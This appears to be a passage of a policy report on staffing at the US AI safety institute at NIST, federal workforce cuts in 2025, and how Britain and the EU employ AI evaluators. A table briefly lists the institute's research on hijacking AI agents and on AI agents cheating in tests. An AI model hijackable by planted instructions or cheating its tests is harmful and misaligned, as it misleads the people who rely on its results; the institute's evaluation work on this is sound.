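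Temporary leadership was common across NIST. In June 2025 NIST listed an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting head of the agency. By March 2026 its CHIPS research programme also had an acting director, after the previous one left, according to the minutes of NIST's advisory committee (*VCAT March 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

Evaluators on trial periods need senior officials to certify them, and those on fixed terms need officials to extend their appointments, so these gaps may affect them more than staff in an established division. Raman has the authority to decide such cases for NIST, but he is also responsible for the rest of the agency, and the institute has no full-time director to argue for its staff.

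### What expertise left

Two assessments provide the best evidence of the institute's technical skill. When Kelly left in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in government could match it, though she had a reason to praise her own staff. Transformer's July 2026 article also rated the institute's talent highly, although it was otherwise critical of the institute's position. Christiano, who had joined in April 2024, was still at the institute then, so NIST must have allowed his appointment to continue through the dismissals and for more than two years.

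He has since stopped doing part of the work the government hired him to do. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. The foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the institute and said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Recusal is a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but it means the institute can no longer use its best-known specialist for its main task. Because he still works there, a count of departures would not include him.

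The Associated Press reported other departures from the institute but gave no names or numbers. Andrew Kane was chief of staff by March 2026, a post Mara Campbell had held on an acting basis two years earlier. Leaders' moves are easier to trace than engineers' because departments announce them. An evaluator who built the tests for cyberattacks could leave for a company without any public notice.

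Some staff may also have left because their terms expired. If NIST hired its first evaluators in mid-2024 on two-year terms, it had to extend those terms in mid-2026 or lose the staff, while the institute's leadership was passing from Burns to Fall to Raman. This is a guess based on later job advertisements, since the terms of the 2024 appointments are not public. If it is right, mid-2026 was the first time that end dates could have affected the institute, and the personnel figures for 2025 would not include any resulting departures.

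Two former officials who described the institute's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff.

### What the institute produced

The institute's public work did not stop in 2025, and in some areas it grew.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Joint tests with the British institute of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
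| January 2025 | First experiments on hijacking AI agents, with code that other evaluators could use |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| By March 2026 | Draft guidance on automated tests; publications on statistics for evaluations and on monitoring models after release; research on how AI agents cheat in tests |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro; testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
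| After 16 June 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| Autumn 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do |

The institute's clearest growth was in its agreements with companies. It had two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it renegotiated both and added three more in May 2026, so five companies had agreed to let it test models before release. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website that same month without explanation.

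Cooperation with other agencies also survived. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce on the national security risks of AI models, with members from agencies including the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency. The taskforce was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026 that a request for views on the security of AI agents had drawn about 400 submissions.

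The models the institute tested changed more than the amount of work it did. Both models in the 2024 joint tests were American, and the institute published its findings. Every model assessment in the table after January 2025 covers a Chinese model. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included that emphasis among the seventeen tasks it gave the institute. Testing of American models continued under the company agreements, which let results be shared confidentially, so the public could see less of the work.

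In June 2026 officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Testing was to continue internally. The executive order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which some officials thought duplicated the institute's existing work.

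Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he asked the White House to let the institute keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He supported the National Security Agency's role but argued that published findings helped outside researchers and that the DeepSeek reports helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

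The pause was only partial. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the Wall Street Journal's report, and in November NIST's website still listed the institute's assessment of the model. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the instruction may have applied only to some kinds of report. Guidance documents also continued to appear.

Transformer found another sign that the institute had fallen behind. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that the American one had. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it looks, because the companies choose what to include and the documents would omit results that the US institute shared only within government. In September 2025, OpenAI publicly credited the institute with finding security flaws in its ChatGPT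 agent, which suggests that the staff who remained after the cuts earlier that year could still find weaknesses.

The institute also had little influence over what the government did with its results. Fall's office seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department blocked access to it, and Fall attended technical meetings with the company, but Transformer attributed the decision mainly to a contest among presidential advisers and cabinet secretaries. An evaluator may find this lack of influence as discouraging as an insecure contract, particularly if an AI company would act on the same finding within a day.

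It is hard to tell how much more the institute would have done with a stable staff. Output is easier to measure in a neighbouring part of NIST, the programme that checks commercial encryption products for the government. That programme cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in January 2026. Its manager, David Hawes, told the advisory board that this progress was "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter had those people stayed. The institute's output was steady in 2025 and early 2026, but it may also have been lower than it would have been with a stable staff. Nobody has published a comparable measure of the tests it could not run.

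### What officials say it needs

Congress kept the institute's funding at $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 through 2026. Over the same period, its agreements with companies rose from two to five, and the AI Action Plan gave it seventeen more tasks.

At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Jay Obernolte said it would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI had also called for the government to strengthen the institute, even though the institute tests OpenAI's models.

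Kratsios's explanation was mostly about recruitment. He said the specialists who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and the government needed an organisation that could recruit them for "tours of duty". On that view, evaluators would leave after a few years and the institute would have to keep replacing them. Two months later, NIST marked all six of the institute's teams as not hiring.

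## Were new staff and new technical units cut more than established ones?

New federal employees left at a somewhat higher rate than established ones in 2025, but most of those who left resigned or retired. The rate depended more on the agency than on how new the employee was. Among technical units, the government closed an eleven-year-old software team, dismissed and then recalled many medical device reviewers, and apparently left the US institute's evaluators in place.

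### Who left in 2025

The best figures come from *Federal Workforce* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 9 June that covers 11 agencies with health or safety missions. About 53,000 of the agencies' probationary and trial employees, or 19%, left during 2025, compared with 15% of all staff and about 14% of staff outside this group.

| Agency | Probationary staff who left | All staff who left |
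|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 42% | 30% |
| Energy | 34% | 19% |
| Health and Human Services | 34% | 24% |
| Commerce (includes NIST) | 28% | 21% |
| Transportation | 25% | 14% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 23% | 22% |
| Interior | 22% | 31% |
| Homeland Security | 18% | 11% |
| Veterans Affairs | 17% | 11% |
| Defense | 14% | 14% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 11% | 17% |

The Defense Department employed about half of the probationers in the sample, so it pulls down their average departure rate. Without it, 23% of probationers left, compared with about 15% of all staff. The Interior Department is probably a special case. Its National Park Service lost 46% of its staff but only 15% of its probationers, most likely because seasonal workers leave every year and do not count as probationers.

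GAO picked agencies whose work affects areas such as air travel, food safety, infectious disease and nuclear security, rather than a random sample. It left out some agencies that had exemptions from the administration's layoff plans, such as the exemptions for law enforcement and border security. The results therefore do not describe the whole government. Within the chosen agencies, GAO gave separate figures only for parts with more than 10,000 employees, so there are none for a unit the size of the US institute.

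GAO found that 78.6% of the probationers who left had resigned or retired, while 17.8% had been dismissed, laid off or otherwise left involuntarily. The shares for all staff were almost identical, at 78.9% and 18.1%. Of all probationers, about 3.3% left involuntarily, compared with 2.7% of all staff. Easy dismissal probably didn't cause most of the gap between new and established staff, because involuntary exits would then have made up a larger share of departures among probationers.

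That comparison is rough because GAO's "probationary" category, which comes from OPM's tenure records, combines several groups that GAO could not separate. It includes people on conditional appointments, some of whom had already finished probation and gained full protection, and established employees on probation as new managers. The category is certainly wide, since GAO's 11 agencies alone had about 333,000 "probationary" employees in December 2024, while Fortune (2025) reported that 220,000 people across the whole government had less than a year's service that March. Two-year trial periods explain only part of the difference.

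GAO also could not tell how many departed employees later returned, and it did not publish rates for earlier years. New employees tend to quit more often than established ones in ordinary years, so part of the gap may not be specific to 2025.

The gap between probationers and all staff also depends on how departure rates are calculated. GAO divided departures by the average number of probationers during the year. At the Energy Department, the number of probationers fell from 4,301 to 2,062 because some people left, others completed their probation and the department hired few replacements. Dividing by the number at the start of the year instead gives departure rates of 25% for probationers and 18% for all staff, a gap about half as wide as the published one.

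A second report, GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), breaks down 377,722 departures from 22 large agencies between January 2025 and January 2026. Agencies recorded only 6,697 of these as dismissals during a probationary or trial period and 6,331 as layoffs. About 129,000 people left under the deferred resignation programme, the paid exit offer of early 2025, and another 173,000 resigned or retired in other ways.

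According to the California court, agencies dismissed 25,406 probationers in February and March 2025, far more than the final count of 6,697. Agencies later took many of them back, and some of those people may then have resigned. A reversed dismissal could still have ended a career, but it would appear in the count as a resignation or not at all.

### Losses at science agencies

The science agencies shrank mainly because people resigned and the agencies hired few replacements. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used OPM data to show that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% in a year, after falling by 8% over the previous 26 years. New hires made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any science agency.

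Zhang's article for the American Institute of Physics reports staff losses of 15% at the Energy Department and 17% at NIST. The APS News reprint, *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026), swaps the two figures. The original is right, since OPM data published by GAO show that the Energy Department had 17,607 employees at the end of 2024 and 14,955 a year later, a fall of 15%.

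The correct figure depends on the date. GAO's second report, which used agencies' own counts of people in paid status, found 12,431 employees at the Energy Department on 10 January 2026, down 29%. Part of the difference probably comes from deferred resignations, since people eligible to retire could stay on the payroll until 31 December.

Layoffs played little part in the science agencies' losses, except at the National Institutes of Health, where OPM recorded 807 in 2025. It recorded four at the National Science Foundation and none at the Energy Department, NIST or the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The deferred resignation programme accounted for a smaller share of departures at NIST than elsewhere, about 80 of more than 700.

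The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, counted nearly 95,000 jobs lost at science agencies between September 2024 and December 2025 (Bravender, 2026, *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies*). By February 2026 the total had risen to nearly 118,000 (Government Executive, *Weakening career staff while boosting political appointees at science agencies*). The Partnership defines science agencies broadly, including the Forest Service, so we can infer little about laboratories in particular from these figures.

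### Five technical units

Such totals do not show what happened to small teams. Five cases differ in age, legal basis, and the methods the government used to cut them.

| Unit | Age and legal basis in early 2025 | Cut | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18F, General Services Administration | 11 years; set up by the Obama administration | Layoff of the whole unit, about 85 people | Closed; appeal pending in March 2026 |
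| CHIPS Program Office, Commerce | Under three years; runs subsidies under a 2022 law | About 40 probationers dismissed, about 20 deferred resignations | Reinstated on paid leave, then mostly dismissed again |
| National Science Foundation | 75 years; created by statute | About 170 probationers and experts dismissed | Probationers recalled; agency a third smaller by January 2026 |
| Device centre, Food and Drug Administration | Decades old; duties set by statute, with industry fees paying for many reviewers | Roughly 180 to 240 probationers dismissed | Most apparently recalled within days; more cuts in April |
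| AI Corps, Homeland Security | One year; departmental initiative | Unclear | Unclear |

18F was a team of engineers and designers at the General Services Administration (GSA) that helped other agencies buy and build software. It had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies by its tenth anniversary, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). It also built the government's free tax-filing service, Direct File, with the Internal Revenue Service. GSA closed 18F at the start of March 2025 through a reduction in force. Thomas Shedd, a senior GSA official, told staff that the administration had classed the unit as "non-critical".

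Probation rules had little to do with the 18F layoff, which abolished every post, including that of a design manager who had worked there for seven years. The unit had weaknesses that gave an administration looking for savings a reason to close it. Early audits found that it broke procurement rules and cost GSA more than it earned in fees from other agencies. But about a month before the layoff, Elon Musk, then advising the President on spending cuts, posted that 18F had been "deleted", which suggests that the decision came before the formal review.

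About 80 former staff appealed to the MSPB in May 2025, arguing that GSA had targeted them for their perceived political beliefs and for supporting diversity programmes, according to Newsday. The appeal was still pending a year after the closure. The alumni group 18F (2026) wrote that many had by then moved to state and local governments, non-profits and technology firms. They still use their knowledge of how federal agencies buy software, but mostly outside the federal government.

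The CHIPS Program Office's basis in statute did not protect its staff. The office had $39 billion in subsidies to distribute, and the Commerce Department had to recruit specialists to negotiate them. Many were still on probation in early 2025. Reuters reported that about 40 of them were told by email on 3 March that their jobs had ended. About 20 colleagues had just left through deferred resignation. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the departures together came to two-fifths of the office, which implies a staff of about 150 beforehand.

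A dismissed employee gave a much higher figure, two-thirds of the CHIPS staff, in Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). The employee may have meant a different CHIPS office, because Bloomberg Government had earlier reported that a planned cut would affect two-thirds of the staff of the separate $11 billion research programme.

Under the probation rules, the department could dismiss only some CHIPS employees that afternoon, and officials seem to have chosen among them. The cut largely spared the people negotiating contracts with companies. The loss of staff may have mattered more later, because the government had awarded most of the money but not yet paid it. Companies are paid only when they reach construction and manufacturing milestones (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so the office would need staff for years to check those milestones.

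The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, dismissed about 170 people in February 2025. Roughly half were probationers and half were outside experts on intermittent appointments. Route Fifty reported that by early March NSF had begun to reinstate the probationers, after the California court's ruling on probationary dismissals. The ruling did not cover the experts, and NSF did not recall them with the probationers. Such experts advise on fields in which an agency has too little knowledge of its own, so some of the people NSF lost were harder to replace through training than those it reinstated.

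Despite the recall, NSF's staff shrank by about a third, from 1,719 employees at the end of 2024 to 1,161 in January 2026. The agency hired 41 people in that time. More than half of the departures were deferred resignations, so a 75-year-old agency with a statutory mission lost far more staff to voluntary exits than to its mass dismissal.

### Dismissed on Saturday, recalled by the next weekend

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the clearest test of whether mass dismissals of new staff reflect a judgement of their work. Its device centre reviews medical devices, including those that use AI, before they go on sale. The centre had been recruiting in fast-moving fields such as AI and digital health, so it had many newly hired specialists when the FDA began dismissing probationary staff on 15 February 2025. The centre lost more than 220 people, about 10% of its staff, according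 to *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices*, an Associated Press story (Perrone, 2025).

Reviewers received dismissal notices stating that their skills did not fit the agency's needs. Starting the following Friday evening, they received calls and emails rescinding their dismissals "effective immediately". Their supervisors had received no warning or explanation. KFF Health News' *Many Laid-Off FDA Workers Brought Back, While VA Fires 1,400 More* summarised a New York Times report that nearly all of about 180 dismissed device staff would return. MedTech Dive reported that digital health staff were among those reinstated.

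Industry pressure seems to explain the effort to bring back the device centre's staff. Device companies paid more than half of the centre's $791 million budget through fees, in return for prompt reviews, and their trade association complained to the health secretary. Fees alone were not enough. Tobacco companies pay for the whole of the FDA's tobacco centre, which lost about 100 people, and the Associated Press found no similar effort to bring them back. It also found none for the food programme, whose head resigned over the dismissal of nearly 90 staff, including specialists in infant formula and chemical safety.

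An AI safety institute would have a weaker claim on either ground. The companies whose models it tests pay no fees, and no product needs its approval, so a slower institute would not delay any approvals.

The reversal came quickly, but some reviewers had already handed in their laptops and badges. Experts quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, warned that the same number of dismissals would hurt small divisions more than large ones, and that remaining staff would become wary of making controversial decisions.

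Most of the recalled reviewers then had to work through a second round of cuts in April 2025. MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* later described the device centre as short-staffed and overworked. New employees made up the first wave of losses, but only 672 of the 4,547 people who left the FDA in 2025, about a seventh, were probationary by GAO's definition.

### The AI Corps and the talent surge

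The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up its AI Corps through a hiring sprint announced in February 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS names Michael Boyce to lead its AI Corps* (2024) described a team of experts, modelled on the White House's U.S. Digital Service, to help with work such as intercepting fentanyl, combating online child abuse and assessing disaster damage. The corps was even younger than the US institute, and no member recruited through the sprint could have served more than about a year when the mass dismissals began.

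The Corps is the least well documented of the five cases. DHS dismissed more than 400 people that February, and a spokesperson said that managers had chosen "non-mission critical personnel in probationary status", according to The Hill's *Trump administration ousts more than 400 DHS employees in ongoing workforce purge*. It is unclear whether any of those dismissed belonged to the Corps. DHS had about 34,000 employees in GAO's probationary category, so it dismissed just over 1% of them in that round. The rules would have let it dismiss many more.

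There is more evidence about the wider group of AI experts, including the Corps, whom the Biden administration recruited into government through its "National AI Talent Surge." According to Lawfare, the White House counted 250 recruits by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 others within a year. Bennett reported in TIME in April 2025 that Trump's cuts had undermined this effort, and TIME found that most of the roughly 200 experts hired in Biden's last 18 months had gone.

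Some of the specialists lost their jobs after Musk's team took over the U.S. Digital Service, perhaps as probationary employees, while others left when GSA closed its technology office, according to The Independent. The overall claim came mainly from former officials, without a list of names or agencies. It is plausible, though, because specialists recruited in 2023 and 2024 had short service and often worked in units that the new administration wanted to replace.

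Earlier in April 2025 the administration had told every agency to find and hire more people with AI experience. That order could restore the number of specialists, but new hires still have to learn an agency's data systems, its procurement rules and the work their predecessors left unfinished. The pattern continued into 2026. Bracken (2026), in *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*, described a Treasury unit that was recruiting technology staff and promoting AI in November. The Treasury had lost 26% of its workforce by January.

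### Established offices that shrank

Offices with long-serving staff also shrank when they lost political support or their staff accepted offers to leave. OPM, which writes the rules on federal employment, had 35% fewer employees in March 2026 than at the end of 2024. According to MeriTalk, 57% of those who left had served for 11 years or more, and so had the protection of those rules. HR Dive reported that most took deferred resignation and about 10% were laid off.

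The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government and infrastructure networks, lost about a third of its staff. Some received layoff notices during the October 2025 government shutdown. A Department of Homeland Security official justified the cuts by saying that under Biden the agency had focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). But those notices account for little of the total loss, because Congress cancelled all layoff notices issued between 1 October and 12 November.

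Nobody has measured what CISA can no longer do. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked GAO in August 2026 to find out. The same information is missing for every case here. Agencies record each departure, but not which skills left with the person or whether a replacement has them.

If only age and legal protection mattered, the US institute should have fared worse than 18F, but NIST apparently kept all its evaluators through the March 2025 dismissals.

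### Rules or politics?

One explanation for the 2025 cuts is that the rules made new staff the easiest to remove. Another is that the administration chose its targets for political reasons and used whatever rule was available. If the rules mattered most, agencies should have dismissed new staff even where the administration valued their work. If politics mattered most, favoured agencies should have kept their new staff and disfavoured ones should have lost experienced staff too.

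The nuclear weapons programme supports the first explanation. The National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the American arsenal, and no part of the President's agenda called for weakening it. The agency nevertheless expected to dismiss about 300 of its 1,800 staff in February 2025, after failing to get a national security exemption, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). The government soon tried to rehire people responsible for nuclear weapons. As with the FDA's device reviewers, officials applied a rule about length of service and learned only afterwards what work the staff did.

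The evidence for a political explanation is at least as strong. The government did not need the probation rules to close 18F. An Energy Department spokesman gave a political reason for layoff notices to clean energy offices in October 2025, saying the offices had "played a major role in the Biden administration's war on American Energy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Clean Energy, Minority Business Staff Targeted in Trump Layoffs* (2025). The department's earlier dismissals of probationers began in its loan and supply-chain offices, one employee told Scientific American, though another said they reached the whole department. The rules were broadly the same at the Defense and Energy departments, so they cannot explain why 14% of probationers left Defense and 34% left Energy.

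Some differences between agencies have causes other than politics. Nearly half of the probationary employees at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, left in 2025, although the administration exempted public safety posts from its hiring freeze. Airport screening is demanding and many recruits quit early, and pay or working conditions may explain more of these departures than any order from the administration.

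The cases suggest that the main effect of the probation rules was to speed up the cuts. In February 2025 the rules let agencies remove thousands of people within days, before most department heads had worked out which staff they needed. Political priorities and the resignation offer then shaped most of the losses over the rest of the year. The rules may also have contributed to some resignations, but GAO cannot count the recruits who accepted the offer for fear of dismissal.

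If new staff had been fully protected, 18F would still have closed, since its experienced staff lost their jobs with everyone else. The FDA would have had to justify each dismissal or run a layoff with 60 days' notice, which would have given device companies time to object before the reviewers left. The US institute would have depended less on officials at NIST or the Commerce Department choosing to spare its technical staff, but the department could still have abolished the institute.

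## How do other countries employ their AI evaluators?

Governments outside the United States mostly employ their AI evaluators for a fixed period. The UK hires them on two-year contracts, the European Commission employs many specialists for up to six years, and Japan borrows much of its institute's staff from ministries and companies. Most of these evaluators are harder to dismiss suddenly than American ones, but an institute can still lose much of its staff when contracts or secondments end. The British institute, the largest and best documented, has changed several of its leaders since 2024, but there is no public sign of a mass dismissal or a hiring freeze.

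### Britain's institute has no statute either

The UK government launched its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is a division of a ministry with no separate legal existence, so ministers could close, shrink or move it without asking Parliament. DSIT's annual report (2026) shows how easily a ministry can reorganise its bodies. DSIT turned Building Digital UK, an executive agency with its own management, into a directorate in November 2025 and absorbed the UK Space Agency five months later.

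The institute (AISI) has had political support so far. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept it. In October 2026 Andy Burnham's government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It already had £66 million a year and what it described as long-term resourcing commitments.

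The UK's AI Safety Institute had about 250 staff by spring 2026, according to its advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. More than 100 of them were technical. The US institute's budget could pay for fewer than 50 people in total.

The British institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models, so a large staff does not guarantee that it will have models to test. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days.

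### Two-year contracts without open competition

British law requires the civil service to hire on merit after fair and open competition, as the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) explain. The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it.

The institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the two sides devised a "class approval". The Commission agreed in advance to a small number of appointments instead of examining each one, provided that the posts were of certain types and the candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results, then raised the ministry's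 allowance and later extended the method to other organisations.

The exemption solves a problem that direct hire solves in the United States, and it has a similar drawback. Most of these appointments can last no more than two years (Civil Service Commission, 2024). In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a technical post as a temporary job, loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a software engineering manager, two research engineers and a chief information security officer at the institute, with dates in September and October 2025. All four have 24-month temporary appointments, so their jobs will end in autumn 2027 unless extended.

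By contrast, permanent employees made up 93% of DSIT's core staff in 2025–26. The institute also employs experienced civil servants, who normally hold permanent posts, but it does not publish how many of its 250 staff belong to this group. DSIT's *Response* to questions about appointments since the July 2024 election says that many of the people it had recently appointed by exception were technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service lacked. If the government let every temporary contract lapse, it would therefore lose mainly engineers and researchers, and would keep more of the policy and operations staff.

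According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, a department usually applies the exemption itself, but it needs the Commission's approval to appoint anyone paid at least the minimum salary of a civil service director, and to extend that appointment. The engineers on the 2025 list are in this category, so both the department and the Commission must agree to extend their contracts before they end.

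An evaluator can get a permanent post either by winning an open competition or through a separate exemption that lets the department convert some temporary staff. In its 2024 review, the Commission told departments to track their exceptions and plan for successors. When it checked a year later, only about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations.

The institute's earliest 2024 recruits reached their 24-month limit in 2026, yet it still had more than 100 technical staff that summer. It must have extended many of their contracts or found replacements quickly. Tech Nation's advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months, which suggests that the institute worries more about people leaving early than about having to let them go.

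### Pay that is half allowance

The British institute pays its technical staff far more than ordinary civil servants at the same grade by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the normal salary. AISI's *Cyber Security Researcher*, a 2026 job advertisement, gives the figures for three levels of seniority.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
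| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

The allowance at least doubles the base salary at Level 4 and nearly doubles it at Level 6. But total pay does not seem to have risen. The 2024 advertisement offered the same range, £85,000 to £135,000, with the same base salaries. The ministry's median salary rose by about 5% in a single year.

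The ministry's pension contribution is a generous 28.97%, but AISI's *Careers* specifies that the institute calculates it on base salary. At Level 6, the contribution is about £20,000 a year, roughly half what it would be on the whole package.

DSIT can pay well above these bands. In 2025–26, 13 employees of the ministry and its agencies earned more than its highest-paid director, who received between £205,000 and £210,000. The highest-paid of the 13 earned £312,000. Some of them may work for the institute, though DSIT does not identify them. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute hires its specialists at lower salaries than the private sector pays.

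For technical posts, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas the US institute employs only American citizens. This gives it many more candidates, but the end of a contract is more serious for foreign evaluators on sponsored work visas, who usually have about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

### Dismissal and redundancy in Britain

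Employees in Britain have until now needed two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, so an evaluator on a 24-month contract would qualify at about the time the job ended. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the qualifying period to six months from 1 January 2027. An evaluator who joined in June 2026 should therefore gain the right on that date, and one who joins in January 2027 will have it for the last 18 months of a two-year contract. The Act also removes the cap on compensation for lost earnings, which matters most to well-paid staff.

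Civil service probation usually lasts six months, so it will be about as long as the period without full legal protection. Employees can go to a tribunal from their first day if they were dismissed mainly for whistleblowing or for their political opinions. Unlike OPM, a British tribunal is independent of the employer. It hears witnesses and can order the ministry to disclose its records.

Under British law, unlike American law, not renewing a fixed-term contract is a dismissal, so an employee with enough service can ask a tribunal whether the reason and the procedure were fair. British employees on successive fixed-term contracts generally become permanent after four years, unless the employer can justify another fixed term. Four years is also the limit for the US institute's evaluators. The British institute's earliest recruits will reach four years from late 2027.

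A ministry could still close the institute. Tribunals mostly award money and seldom order an employer to take somebody back, so these rights make a cut slower and more expensive but don't prevent it. If the work had genuinely ended, redundancy would be a fair reason for dismissal, provided the ministry consulted the staff, chose fairly among them and looked for other posts. Civil servants at risk of redundancy can use a scheme that guarantees an interview for vacancies whose minimum requirements they meet. Severance pay comes from the Civil Service Compensation Scheme, which generally pays a month's salary for each year of service, so an engineer with two years' service would get about two months' pay.

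DSIT rarely uses compulsory redundancy for its own staff. Its core department and agencies, which employ more than 4,000 people, recorded one compulsory redundancy in 2025–26 and one the year before. Another eight people left in 2025–26 with agreed payments. Its research councils and other outside bodies recorded 31 compulsory redundancies. These figures may not include evaluators whose contracts ran out.

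Britain's wider civil service is under more pressure than its AI Security Institute. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the government has set ambitious savings targets for administrative budgets and is using voluntary exits and redundancies to help meet them. The AI Security Institute has grown during this period because ministers chose to spend more on it, and they can change that at the next spending review.

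### Who has left the British institute

The ministry's turnover gives a rough idea of normal losses. In 2025–26, 12.8% of its core staff left, and about half of them went to other parts of the civil service. At that rate, an institute of 250 would lose 32 people a year. The institute does not publish its own rate, which could well be higher because most of its researchers have short contracts and outside offers.

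Changes at the top are easier to follow:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the founding members, left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- Oliver Ilott, the director, became an acting director general in the ministry in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported.
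- Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has left. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving praised the institute's depth of talent and its access to senior officials, and planned to continue as an adviser.
- Yarin Gal is also now a former research director.
- Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

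In June 2026 the institute advertised for two joint leaders. AISI's *Director* would manage relations with government and the security services, and its *Chief Research Officer* would set technical strategy. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

This is a lot of change in two years, and it resembles the turnover among the US institute's directors, but people left in different circumstances. Ilott was promoted within the same ministry, Leung and Irving kept a formal connection, and the British institute had an interim director while it recruited. None of the accounts suggests that ministers forced anyone out. Unlike the US institute, Britain's AI Security Institute was still recruiting in October 2026. Its *Current openings* listed eight entries that month, at least four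 of which were general invitations to express interest.

Civil servants who leave for a company must also follow rules on outside appointments, which can restrict what they do for up to a year, or two years for senior staff. DSIT approved all 33 applications under these rules in 2025–26 and attached conditions to 12. The rules may delay an evaluator's move to an AI company or narrow the new job, but on these figures they rarely stop it.

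The clearest documented case of cuts at a British AI research body is at the Alan Turing Institute, a charity outside the civil service that depends heavily on government money. The institute cut jobs and dropped research projects, and its chief executive announced her resignation in September 2025 after a period of staff unrest, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. It also uses fixed-term contracts. In June 2026 it advertised a two-year post, paying £45,505 to £51,465, that could require high-level security clearance. The AI Security Institute's lowest listed package for a cyber researcher is more than £30,000 higher.

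### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision in January 2024, inside the department that handles digital policy. The EU's AI Act then made the Commission responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models through the office. This work has a stronger legal basis than that of the American or British institute, because the Commission cannot drop it without a change in the law. However, the Act leaves the Commission to decide how many people do the work and on what contracts.

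EU institutions employ permanent officials, chosen through long competitions, and several kinds of temporary staff. The AI Office recruited its first technology specialists as contract agents, who are hired for a limited time on a separate pay scale. The EU's staff rules limit these contracts to six years within one institution. Temporary agents in permanent posts can serve four years and then up to two more. National governments can also lend experts, normally for up to four years. The Commission also generally limits a person's non-permanent employment to seven years in any twelve-year period.

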